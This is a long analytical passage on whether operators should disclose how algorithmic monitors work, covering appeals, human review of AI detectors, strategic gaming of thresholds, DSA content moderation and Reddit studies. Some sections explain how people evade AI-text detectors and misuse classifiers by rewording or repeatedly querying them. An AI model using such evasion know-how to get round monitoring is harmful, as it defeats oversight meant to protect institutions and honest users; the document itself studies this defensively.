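In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) did find effects on perceived fairness. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional applicant whose loan application a bank had refused with the help of an algorithm. Each participant read one of 24 versions of the story, which varied in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked decisions on which the algorithm had low confidence, whether Kim could contest the result, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. When Kim could contest, either the same system reconsidered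 with new information or a new person made a new decision.

Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as much fairer, and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings once the other factors were set aside. The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and likewise accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings of the procedure. The employee's checks made no detectable difference. Explanations did not make the right to contest seem more valuable, although in theory a person needs an explanation to contest a decision.

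Participants also rated whether Kim had a voice in the process, on a scale from -3 to 3. The average was -1.84 with no appeal, -0.81 when Kim could send new information and -0.65 when a new person would decide. Both kinds of appeal raised the rating, but people still thought that Kim had little say.

None of this shows whether explanations get errors corrected. Nobody in the experiment appealed, and the story did not establish that the refusal was wrong, so the researchers had no errors to count. A direct test would need cases where the truth is known, such as essays that students wrote under supervision. Researchers could then compare how often wrongly flagged students and actual cheats got the decision reversed, with and without seeing the evidence.

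The preference for human reviewers shows why appellants' satisfaction with a review can differ from its accuracy. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, found the preference stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. They suggest that people see a human reviewer as easier to influence than an algorithm. A reviewer who is easy to influence would please both innocent and guilty appellants, but would not necessarily be better at telling them apart.

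Who the reviewer is also affects how fair a process seems. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites research in which people thought it less fair to appeal to the original decision maker than to a new one. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment about a city trying to detect illegal holiday rentals, which is closer to AI-use monitoring than a loan decision is. Its 223 participants thought a human working with an AI system was more able and more benevolent than a fully automated system. The paper describes human intervention as input from someone with the competence and authority to change the output. An instructor who can only forward a detector's report to a committee does not meet that description.

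### What a reviewer does with a confident accusation

In one experiment, people tended to wrongly reject an AI lie detector's confident accusations, nearly the opposite of what critics of detectors often fear, which is that a reviewer who sees a high score will simply accept it. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 lay people judge whether ten short personal statements, for instance about a car accident, were true. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious detector, which was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for the others. The verdict appeared on a slider from -50, a confident "lie", to +50, a confident "true", and participants answered on an identical slider.

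When the detector called a statement a lie, participants' own answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the detector's. When it called a statement true, their answers were only 5 points closer to "lie". They disagreed more with the weak detector's accusations (22 points) than with the strong one's (17), and they disagreed more when accusations were more confident.

The link with the detector's confidence comes partly from the scale. Someone who ignored the detector and left the slider in the middle would be 45 points away from a very confident verdict and 5 points away from a hesitant one. But this would apply equally to accusations and clearances, whereas the distance between people's answers and the detector's grew with confidence only for accusations. Participants therefore seem to have been reluctant to call someone a liar based on a machine's verdict.

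This reluctance did not make them accurate. Loconte and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen true statement would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. The strong detector alone scored 0.90, and people who could see its verdicts scored 0.76. With the weak detector, people scored 0.57 against the detector's 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. People overrode the strong detector often enough to do worse than it did, so they were evidently poor at spotting its mistakes.

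This gives a flagged person some reassurance that a reviewer can see a score and still disagree with it, but no reason to think the reviewer will disagree in the right cases. The experiment also differs from a misconduct hearing, because participants had no stake in being right and nobody suffered if they called a statement a lie. The researchers also assigned the confidence levels at random, so very confident verdicts were right no more often than hesitant ones. A real detector's score should be more informative, so a reviewer would lose more by discounting it.

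Whether a reviewer chose to see the score may also affect how much they trust it. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which some people always saw a lie detector's prediction and others could choose whether to see it. Those who chose to see it were more likely to follow an accusation than those who always saw it. Similarly, an instructor who runs a single suspicious essay through a detector may be more likely to believe a high score than one who receives a report on every essay.

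A reviewer is more likely to correct a monitor's mistake by looking at evidence the monitor did not have. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis finding that people and AI tend to do better together on tasks where people alone already outperform the AI. Lay people are no better than chance at telling lies from truths, so their rereading a statement adds little, and the same may be true of rereading a flagged essay. Drafts or a conversation with the student would give the reviewer independent evidence.

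One argument for delaying disclosure comes from interviewing techniques. Loconte and colleagues list "Strategic Use of Evidence" among the methods that raise human lie detection to around 70%. The interviewer asks for the person's account before revealing the evidence, because a liar's story is likely to conflict with it. A panel could likewise ask a student how they wrote the essay before showing them the highlighted sentences. The method suits evidence that can contradict a story, such as a log of pasted text. A score of 0.87 doesn't conflict with any specific part of a student's account, so a panel gains little by withholding it. In either case, the student needs to see the evidence before the panel decides.

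### People who cannot use the evidence

Even a well-run appeal may mostly serve people with the time, money and confidence to use it. Submissions to the Australian consultation made this point repeatedly, and some wanted the government to support people who contest decisions. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, by the platform governance researcher Carolina Are, describes similar barriers for activists, sex workers and LGBTQIA+ users trying to recover deleted accounts.

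At the conference where 1% of authors break the rule, the detector flags 198 compliant authors. If they appealed as often as the social media users in Myers West's survey did, and won every time, about 102 would still be treated as guilty. Disclosure would persuade some of them to appeal, but no one has measured how many.

Some evidence suggests that explanations make a difference to people with little technical knowledge. In the experiment about Kim's loan, people who knew little about AI rated the information as unfair when the bank gave no explanation, and their ratings rose substantially when it gave one. Ratings rose less among people who knew more about AI. This analysis was exploratory. Of the 134 people who read an explanation, 23 warned that more information could make a decision harder to understand.

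Advocates can close part of the gap. Some submissions proposed letting lawyers and other groups contest decisions on a person's behalf, or letting people bring class actions. Participants in Vaccaro and colleagues' workshops on content moderation also asked for representation. A student union adviser who had seen fifty detector reports would know which weaknesses to look for, but the university would have to show advisers the reports. Collective challenges can be slow, however. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that affected people and public interest groups took seven years to get Arkansas to abandon its algorithm for allocating home care, and that the dispute over automated fraud checks on Dutch childcare benefits lasted eight.

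An organisation can also review every flag before it punishes anyone, so that flagged people don't have to ask for a review. The conference would have 358 flags to check, 160 of them on real violators. The AI company with ten million users would have about 100,800, and hurried checks might catch few mistakes.

Placing the burden of proof on the accuser protects even people who never reply. If the conference required 95% certainty, a flag alone would not be enough at a base rate of 1% or 5%, and an author who did not reply would keep their paper. The organisers would also have to let off the 800 violators whom the detector flags at the 5% base rate, unless they found more evidence. An author or adviser would still need to see that evidence to check that it met the standard.

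## How disclosure can help people evade a monitor

Evidence that lets an innocent author rebut a flag can also show a guilty author what to change next time. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) traces this problem to proxies. An algorithm can seldom measure what its operator cares about, so it measures something that usually goes along with it. A health insurer might use customers' step counts as a proxy for their health. A customer who takes up running improves both, while one who straps the tracker to a dog improves only the count. The second customer is gaming the algorithm, which means changing the measurement without changing what it stands for. The term doesn't imply blame, and it also covers students who take a crash course for a university entrance test.

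Bambauer and Zarsky list four ways to game an algorithm: avoiding it, changing one's conduct, giving it false data, and flooding it with misleading cases. A student could avoid an AI detector by choosing a course that doesn't use one, change their conduct by rewording an AI-written essay, or give false data by inventing a drafting history. Flooding usually takes many people acting together.

Gaming a monitor also harms people who don't do it. If smugglers learn that police treat a certain highway as suspicious, they avoid it, and most of the drivers police still stop there are innocent. In the same way, if cheats learn to stay under a detector's threshold, a larger share of the people it flags are honest.

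### Who adjusts when the threshold is public

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this worry. In its opening example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do better. If the school used the number of books to choose pupils, parents could buy books and leave them unread. In the model, the operator publishes a classifier, and each person then changes their features if the benefit of a better result exceeds the cost of the change.

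Suppose a detector scores papers from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 80 or more. Lowering a score costs an author 1 per point, in effort or lost quality, and avoiding a flag is worth 10. An author adjusts if

cost per point × points to lose < benefit

so anyone who scores from 80 to just under 90 can profitably get below the threshold. The width of this band is the benefit divided by the cost per point. If the conference doubled the penalty, avoiding a flag might be worth 20, and almost every violator could afford to escape.

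The conference can respond by lowering the threshold by the width of the band, to 70. A violator who scores 85 now has to lose more than 15 points to gain 10, and gives up. But honest authors who score between 70 and 80 also have to adjust, and the detector flags those who don't.

The table applies this to the earlier conference, where 200 of 20,000 authors broke the rule. Suppose that 60 of the 160 violators and 150 of the 198 honest authors above the original threshold score between 80 and 90, and that another 20 violators and 300 honest authors score between 70 and 80.

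| Threshold | Who adjusts | Violators flagged | Honest authors flagged | Chance that a flagged author broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, secret | Nobody | 160 | 198 | 45% |
| 80, public | Only violators | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| 80, public | Everyone who gains by it | 100 | 48 | 68% |
| 70, public | Only violators | 160 | 498 | 24% |
| 70, public | Everyone who gains by it | 160 | 198 | 45% |
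| 70, secret | Nobody | 180 | 498 | 27% |

If only violators adjust, publishing the threshold of 80 lets 60 of them escape and makes a flag weaker evidence of a violation. If honest authors adjust too, far fewer of them get flagged, and a flag becomes stronger evidence than it was under secrecy. This assumes that most honest authors with high scores are just above the threshold, while many violators are well above it.

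Honest authors have less reason to adjust, however, because they don't expect a flag. Those who try may also make things worse. In an earlier study, reviewers' permitted polishing looked much more suspicious after a humanizer reworded it. A university that has to be sure before it punishes anyone cares most about the table's last column, while an AI company trying to stop a few dangerous users may care more about how many violators it catches.

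Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They estimated how much each change to a message would burden a spammer. Writing a longer message was almost no burden, but removing a link was harder on them because the link was often the point of the message. Their classifier took these burdens into account, and it beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little and some of the estimates were wrong. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated the exercise with a different method. Once the simulated people could adapt, the accuracy of a classifier that did not account for gaming fell from 81% to about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing, while one designed to account for gaming reached about 80%.

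These are simulations that assume everyone who can gain by adjusting does so. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that many controlled experiments show how people could get around detection in academic publishing, but that there is little direct evidence of how authors and reviewers have adapted to real policies. We therefore don't yet know which row of the table would describe a real conference.

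### A live score compared with a single explanation

An evader who can query the monitor does not need the operator to publish the threshold. How much they learn depends on how much information each result contains and how many results they can get.

A yes-or-no flag gives at most one bit of information, while a whole-number score from 0 to 100 can give almost seven. A violator who revises a paper and sees its score fall from 88 to 84 knows that the revision helped. If both scores are above the threshold, a yes-or-no flag would stay the same, and the violator wouldn't know that.

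An explanation after a decision gives the same kind of information, but only once and about a paper the author can no longer change. An author who learns that their flagged paper scored 88 knows that the threshold is no higher than 88, but knows little about how their next paper will score. To get another explanation, they have to risk another penalty. Someone who can run drafts through the detector before submitting can keep revising without that risk until the score is low enough.

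The number of queries matters partly because it affects the cost of gaming. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm whose current decisions change the future cost of gaming, and cites evidence that lax oversight lowers that cost. In the conference example, if free, unlimited queries halved the cost of lowering a score by one point, the band of violators who could escape would widen from 10 points to 20. Bambauer and Zarsky list making a system harder to test repeatedly as one way operators can fight gaming.

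People can also pool what they learn. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a campaign that collected data from the public to reconstruct SCHUFA, Germany's secret credit-scoring system. In the paper's simplest simulation, which had only a threshold to find, a person who had seen about 30 past yes-or-no decisions could estimate it almost exactly. When the rule used six features, people were still making serious mistakes after seeing 4,096 decisions. Explanations given to many flagged people may therefore expose a simple rule faster than a complex one.

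American police have long had to document and explain their grounds for every arrest and for most stops and searches, so drug gangs receive a steady supply of explanations for individual cases. As Bambauer and Zarsky describe, police can respond by relying on things that smugglers can't easily change. They can watch bridges that are hard to avoid, or use dogs to smell the drugs.

Several AI-text detectors, including GPTZero, let anyone paste in a text and see the result. If a university uses one of these, showing an accused student the score does little to help cheats, because they could have checked their essays before submitting them. Students who wrote honestly had no reason to check, so withholding the score is more likely to leave them uninformed. Turnitin's detector is harder to try because only staff see its reports by default, so showing students its scores reveals more.

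Misuse classifiers lie somewhere in between. Anyone with an account can send requests and, if blocks are visible, see which ones get through, but the company can count and investigate repeated attempts from the same account. Hiding the safeguard removes even that feedback. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5 before reversing the policy.

### What secrecy costs the operator

Hardt and colleagues wrote that "Secrecy is not a robust solution", because details of a classifier leak and outsiders can often work out its rule from its results. They allowed that a good classifier might need secrecy in some cases.

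Ghalme and colleagues examined what happens when an operator uses a classifier that accounts for gaming but keeps it secret. They define the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when people have to guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it. If the difference is positive, the operator would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

In the conference example, when the threshold of 70 is public and everyone adjusts, the detector misses 40 violators and wrongly flags 198 honest authors. When the threshold is secret and nobody adjusts, it misses 20 violators but wrongly flags 498 honest authors. Secrecy raises the total from 238 errors to 518, so the price of opacity is 1.4 percentage points. Errors rise because the conference set its threshold low, expecting people to adjust, but withheld the information they needed to do so.

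The researchers used 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper to measure how much hiding the rule raised the classifier's error rate. The increase was about 9 percentage points when simulated applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and still about 4 after they had seen 4,096. Much of the added error came from refusing creditworthy applicants. When applicants had seen few decisions, the classifier refused roughly half of the creditworthy ones it would have approved had they known the rule. One simulated applicant deserved a loan on her true figures, but nearly all her contacts had been refused one. She guessed the rule wrongly, changed her figures and was refused too.

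This result concerns operators who have already tightened their classifier to allow for gaming, so it does not mean that every secret monitor would do better in the open. If the conference had kept its original threshold of 80 and that threshold had stayed secret, it would also have made 238 errors, and no honest author would have had to change anything. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can reduce errors, and that a secretive operator who ignores gaming can sometimes beat the best public classifier.

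*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies an operator who repeatedly changes a classifier without publishing it, while people respond to a weighted average of past versions. This operator makes more mistakes than one who publishes each version, by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one of the paper's results, where γ measures how long people remember past versions. At γ = 0.9, the factor is 10. This theoretical result doesn't forecast any detector's performance, but it shows a weakness in the common advice to change a monitor often and say nothing. People then adjust to versions that no longer exist, and the operator can't predict what they will do.

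An operator can also disclose only part of how its monitor works. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the operator choose both the classifier and how precisely to describe it. They argue that openness can improve accuracy but that full disclosure is not always best. Suppose the conference announces only that its threshold lies between 70 and 80, when it is really 80. A violator who scores 85 has to get below 70 to be safe, which isn't worth the effort. Gambling on a smaller change isn't worthwhile either if the violator thinks every value in the range is equally likely. An honest author who scores 75 stays unflagged without changing anything. The approach fails once violators learn from past decisions that the threshold is always 80, so it too depends on limiting queries.

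The discussion so far measures success by the operator's accuracy, which is not the same as the interests of the people it monitors. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a study of ride-hailing, cites work by Wang and colleagues showing that publishing an algorithm often benefits the firm but not necessarily its users. In the conference example, a published threshold of 70 produces the same flags as a secret threshold of 80, but 300 honest authors have to go to extra trouble to avoid being flagged.

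### When the gaming argument justifies secrecy

Operators often say that people would game a system if they knew how it worked, but don't explain how they would do it. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that gaming does social harm only under certain conditions. The proxy the system uses must be loosely connected to what the operator cares about, and people must be able to change it and find it worthwhile to do so. The change must also lead to a wrong decision, rather than make the person more deserving or correct a mistake.

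The argument has often succeeded in law. The US Internal Revenue Service doesn't let taxpayers learn the scores it uses to choose which returns to audit, although they can learn their credit scores. Cofone and Strandburg cite a federal case suggesting that taxpayers who knew their audit scores might find ways to lower them. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement techniques if disclosure could reasonably be expected to help people get around the law.

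Cofone and Strandburg think that operators can usually disclose a good deal even when full disclosure would be risky. Operators can safely reveal what an algorithm is designed to predict, because the people it evaluates can't change that choice. They can usually also reveal the data the algorithm holds on a person. They can list the features it uses without giving their weights, as credit bureaus do, so that people know what counts but not how much. A university using an AI-text detector could safely show a student the exact text the software received and say that the software estimates AI authorship.

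More generally, they expect most gaming to be difficult because the data often comes from third parties and a complex model combines many features, so people would have to coordinate many changes. This reasoning applies less well to text monitors, because students write every word that a detector reads and the author of a request controls its wording. People also don't need to understand a complex model if they can see how its score changes, or if a tool rewords the text for them.

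Cofone and Strandburg also distrust the motives behind some claims that disclosure leads to gaming. A weak proxy is easier to game than a strong one, so an operator that relies on one has a real reason for secrecy, but can also use secrecy to hide the proxy's weakness. A university that says students could avoid a flag by rewording their work is admitting that its detector responds to wording. It could look for better evidence instead of keeping its current evidence secret.

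*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that the risk of gaming rarely justifies secrecy, because good proxies are hard to game and bad ones make so many mistakes that a person who gets a better result by adjusting may well have deserved it. The paper concludes that anyone who defends secrecy should explain why disclosure is more likely to lead to gaming than to the correction of errors.

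That is a fair demand, and operators of some AI-use monitors can meet it. If a detector wrongly flags 198 honest authors and correctly flags 160 violators, the violators are still more likely to adjust to avoid detection, because they know they are at risk and honest authors mostly don't. Where one success could do great harm, as with a request for help building a weapon, the harm from even a few violators who adjust may outweigh the benefit of correcting many errors.

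### Changes that defeat the monitor and changes that keep the rule

The effect of disclosing a feature depends on what people have to do to change it. Some changes only hide the violation, while others end it, which an operator should welcome.

| What the monitor looks at | What a violator who changes it has done | Risk in telling people about it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of an essay | Still used AI, but the text looks different | High, if rewording is cheap |
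| The phrasing of a request | Still wants the same prohibited help | High |
| The prohibited help itself | No longer asked for it | Low |
| Whether the author declared AI use | Kept a rule that requires a declaration | Low |
| Drafts and editing history | Written the essay, or forged the record | Depends on how hard forgery is |
| Approval as a security tester | Met the operator's conditions, or deceived it | Low, if the operator checks |
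| The age of an account | Waited | Low, if waiting is costly |

An operator deciding whether to disclose a feature that a monitor uses has to ask whether a violator could change it and still get what they wanted. The answer can vary for the same feature. Telling spammers that a filter counts links does little harm if they have to remove a link to malware, because the message then no longer does what they wanted. But if they can put the same link somewhere the filter doesn't look, the disclosure helps them evade it.

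Some features a detector responds to have no connection with the rule, such as the line breaks that changed one detector's verdicts. Violators could exploit these features if the operator disclosed them, but hiding them leaves honest people wrongly flagged. It is better to fix the detector so that it ignores them, since disclosing them would then no longer help violators.

Some details of a monitor need to stay secret only until the check is over. The phrases that ICML hid in its papers would have been useless if reviewers had known about them in advance. Once the reviews were in, the organisers could show an accused reviewer the hidden instruction and the matching phrases without weakening that year's check, then choose new phrases for the following year.

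## Content moderation: what users are told and what they do next

European Union (EU) law requires social media companies to explain their decisions to flagged people, so they do this on a far larger scale than universities or AI companies do. Their experience shows how often people who receive reasons get a decision reversed, and researchers have used their data to study how people behave afterwards.

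### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store what their users provide. A service must send the user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because the material is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must give the decision, the facts behind it, the law or contract clause concerned, and why it applies. The service must also tell the user whether software detected the material, what part automation played in the decision, and how to challenge it.

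Article 17 does not mention scores or thresholds, though a user could argue that a classifier's score is one of the facts the company relied on. A company meets the requirement to disclose automation if it tells the user that software found the post and judged it to be hate speech, whether the classifier gave the post 0.51 or 0.99. Article 15 does require services to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The user learns which rule the company applied, but the company can withhold the score.

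Article 17 also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which is roughly spam. Lawmakers evidently thought spammers had no good claim to an explanation.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Software can sort complaints and suggest answers, but qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means.

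Article 21 lets a user take the dispute, at little or no cost, to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. The platform does not have to disclose a score at this stage either. The EU's data-protection law separately gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

### How often complaints succeed

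The table shows how often users won at each stage. The first two rows come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), and the rest from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The Centre is a certified dispute body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms, and its figures run from April 2025 to March 2026.

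| Who reviewed the decision | Cases | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The platforms themselves, in the DSA's first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| All dispute bodies, first half of 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, removed posts it could examine | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, suspended accounts it could examine | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
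| Appeals Centre Europe, cases where the platform sent no content | 7,378 | All, by default |

The 30% is not the platforms' overall error rate. People who know they broke a rule have less reason to complain, so contested decisions probably include a higher share of mistakes than the rest. Most people never complain. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) counted 353 million statements of reasons from eight social media platforms in the first 100 days of the Commission's public database, which it put at 23.8% of the total. Platforms of all kinds therefore filed about 1.5 billion statements in those 100 days, nine times the number of decisions that users appealed in two years. Many of the unchallenged decisions must have concerned spam or other clear cases, but some will have been mistakes.

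Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. That figure includes complaints from people who wanted someone else's post taken down, and they won 63% of the time. For a flagged person, the relevant rates are 52% for removed posts and 35% for suspended accounts.

The suspension figure is based on few cases because platforms rarely supplied the evidence. The Centre asks platforms for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules before the suspension. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases, or about 2%. Platforms sometimes told the Centre they couldn't find the content, or sent something of little use, such as the user's profile text. If nothing useful arrives within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user without judging whether the suspension was right.

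Other dispute bodies have the same difficulty. Eder, Russo and colleagues compared the reports of five of them in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. At User Rights, in Berlin, 66% of decisions about restricted content were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user. User Rights also reported that platforms' assessments failed in 72% of the cases that received a substantive legal review. Eder and colleagues work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, but they also report its weak results.

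Platforms differ widely in how often they follow independent rulings. TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Counting only cases where complainants got the result they wanted, the rates were 69% for TikTok and below 7% for Meta. A user can therefore be given a reason, appeal, win an independent decision and still not get the account back.

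User Rights sends the platform the user's explanation at the start of a dispute, and some cases end there because the platform reverses its decision at once. This happened in 35.8% of completed cases, although the share was over half at one platform and around 2% at another. Nobody has separated the effect of the user's explanation from the effect of the platform reviewing the case again or wanting to avoid User Rights' fee.

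### What the public database records

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the Commission's database. Anyone can search it, so it is the main source for judging the quality of the reasons. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) summarises earlier research that found platforms formally compliant but tending to leave out informative optional fields. Some entries also conflicted with the platforms' own reports. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database. If users received the same information, the statements were least reliable about whether a decision was automated, which is what someone flagged by software most needs to know.

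The form may be part of the trouble. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with the rules in platforms' terms and found that the two partly cover different subjects. The categories also overlap, so a platform can often choose between several plausible ones. The paper suggests that these problems may partly explain why platforms use catch-all categories so often, but its evidence can't show how much is due to the form and how much to platforms' unwillingness to be specific. Its automatic sorting of the rules also agreed only modestly with a human annotator's.

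These studies examined public entries, which can be less detailed than the notices users receive. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) graded 25 real entries, one per platform, on what a later reader could establish from them, but did not examine the statements sent to users. It does not attribute the gaps to a flaw in the database, which is meant for transparency at scale and has to exclude personal data. An entry can't include the offending post if the post would identify its author. This restriction doesn't apply to a notice sent to the author, so a good notice could quote the sentence at issue even if the public entry could not.

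### Meta's account bans

Complaints about automated enforcement in 2026 centred on Meta, which announced in March that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. By June, AI did half of the company's content review, and its share would grow by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*.

The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) retells several cases that the New York Times reported. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, ran an English-teaching business through accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Article 21 gives people in the EU another way to challenge such decisions,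 so a message like this could lead them to give up too early.

In another case, Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. Rodney sent identity documents and contacted Meta staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper stepped in. She needed to know which posts Meta meant and when they were uploaded, so that she could show she had already lost control of the accounts. A classifier score would not have helped her, because the material may well have broken the rules. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

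Meta rejects the claim that AI has made enforcement worse. A spokesman told the Times that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a fuller statement to the Guardian, in which Meta said its latest tests showed the newer systems making 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average while finding 10% more violations. Meta employees had told the Guardian that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that staff cuts had made errors harder to fix.

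Both accounts could be true, since an average improvement of 13% is compatible with worse results in some languages. The figure may mean 13% fewer mistakes per action, in which case Meta would make more mistakes in total if automation led it to take over 15% more actions. The figure covers only first decisions. On appeal, an AI reviewer with no new evidence is likely to repeat some of the first system's mistakes.

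People who get a late or vague explanation cannot tell whether a restriction was a mistake or deliberate. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, describes restrictions Meta imposed in the autumn on No Kings, an American protest movement, on the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, and on a Senate candidate in Florida. Each time, Meta blamed errors in its systems. Instagram disabled the No Kings account for hours on the day of a nationwide protest. Ballweber (2026), in *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte*, reports Meta's explanation that its AI suspected a bot because the account was unusually active that day. The organisers could easily have explained the activity if Meta had told them at the time. They rejected Meta's explanation and accused the company of censorship. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*,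 reports the same accusation from critics in Europe, where Meta has suspended many queer and progressive accounts without giving a clear reason.

In October 2025 the European Commission found provisionally that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals did not appear to let users explain their case or attach evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta has four months to carry out changes that are now legally binding, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, of November 30, 2026. Ströbele Romero (2026) explains in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that users will get a text field and be able to attach up to three files.

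That would let someone like Rodney submit proof of a hack with the appeal, but it does not settle who reads the proof. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 cases across Europe this year, wants Meta to say who will check the files and how much of the checking software will do. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. The Commission has not found that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content, but it has no open case on Meta's complaint procedures.

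### Whether an explanation changes later behaviour

Supporters of disclosure often add that people who know what they did wrong will stop doing it. Most of the evidence on this comes from Reddit, which has thousands of communities, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. When moderators remove a post, only some leave a public comment explaining why.

The best-known study is *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), which analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts using regression models that adjust for other measured differences between users. Users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of a later removal, and explanations from bots did about as well as those from people. But moderators chose which removals to explain. They may have explained more often to newcomers who seemed willing to learn, or the communities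 that explained may have had clearer rules. The result is a correlation, so it does not prove that the explanations changed anyone's behaviour.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied a larger and more recent set of 11.8 million explained removals, affecting 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025. They gave each user a probability for each of three outcomes: self-censorship (an unusually steep drop in posting), resistance (an unusually high rate of further removals), and compliance (neither of these).

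The average probability of compliance was 0.078 higher after a bot's message than after one from a shared moderator-team account, and 0.045 higher than after one from a moderator's personal account. Self-censorship was highest after messages from team accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally, whereas an anonymous team may make an appeal seem hopeless. Another possible reason is that bots handle easier cases. About 55% of bot messages concerned account issues, such as an account too new to post, compared with 15% of messages from personal accounts. The gap also appeared within each type of violation, which weakens this explanation, but the types are broad.

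Compliance also varied by type of violation. It averaged 0.878 after removals for formatting and 0.765 after removals for harmful or illegal content, where self-censorship and resistance were both higher. Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, especially for harmful content. Reasoned explanations were associated with less resistance to formatting rules, where users can fix a problem such as a missing tag once they know the rule, but with more resistance when the problem was the account, such as its age, which an explanation can't help them change.

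Zhou and colleagues state that their design does not support causal conclusions. They also had no comparison group that got no explanation, so the study can inform how to explain a removal but not whether to explain it. Their measure of compliance can't distinguish people who learned the rule from people who learned to avoid the moderators, because both keep posting and have few further removals.

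Two studies give stronger evidence of causation, but they tested the effect of removing content, not of explaining the removal. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examines ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating community. People who have just broken a rule may calm down anyway, so comparing their behaviour before and after a removal can mislead. The researchers therefore used the delay between a comment and its removal, when some users kept commenting, to see how people behaved after breaking a rule but before moderators acted. Removal reduced later rule-breaking, at least in the short term. The simple before-and-after comparison had also shown politer language and more engagement, but the stricter method found no causal effect on either. This is a good reason for caution about the correlations in the larger Reddit studies.

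Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's classifier scored each comment, and its systems deleted or hid those above certain thresholds. Comments just above and just below a threshold are similar, so if the commenters then behave differently, the moderation is the likely cause. This method, called a regression discontinuity, gives a causal estimate for comments near the threshold but provides little evidence about those far above it.

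Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of 20 comments or fewer, including by other people in the thread. For the person whose comment was deleted, the effect on rule-breaking lasted longer than the effect on commenting overall, so deletion seems to have deterred rule-breaking more than participation. Hiding a comment had small effects that could be due to chance. The study shows that automated enforcement can change behaviour, but it did not vary what Facebook told people, so it did not test whether giving them reasons adds to the effect.

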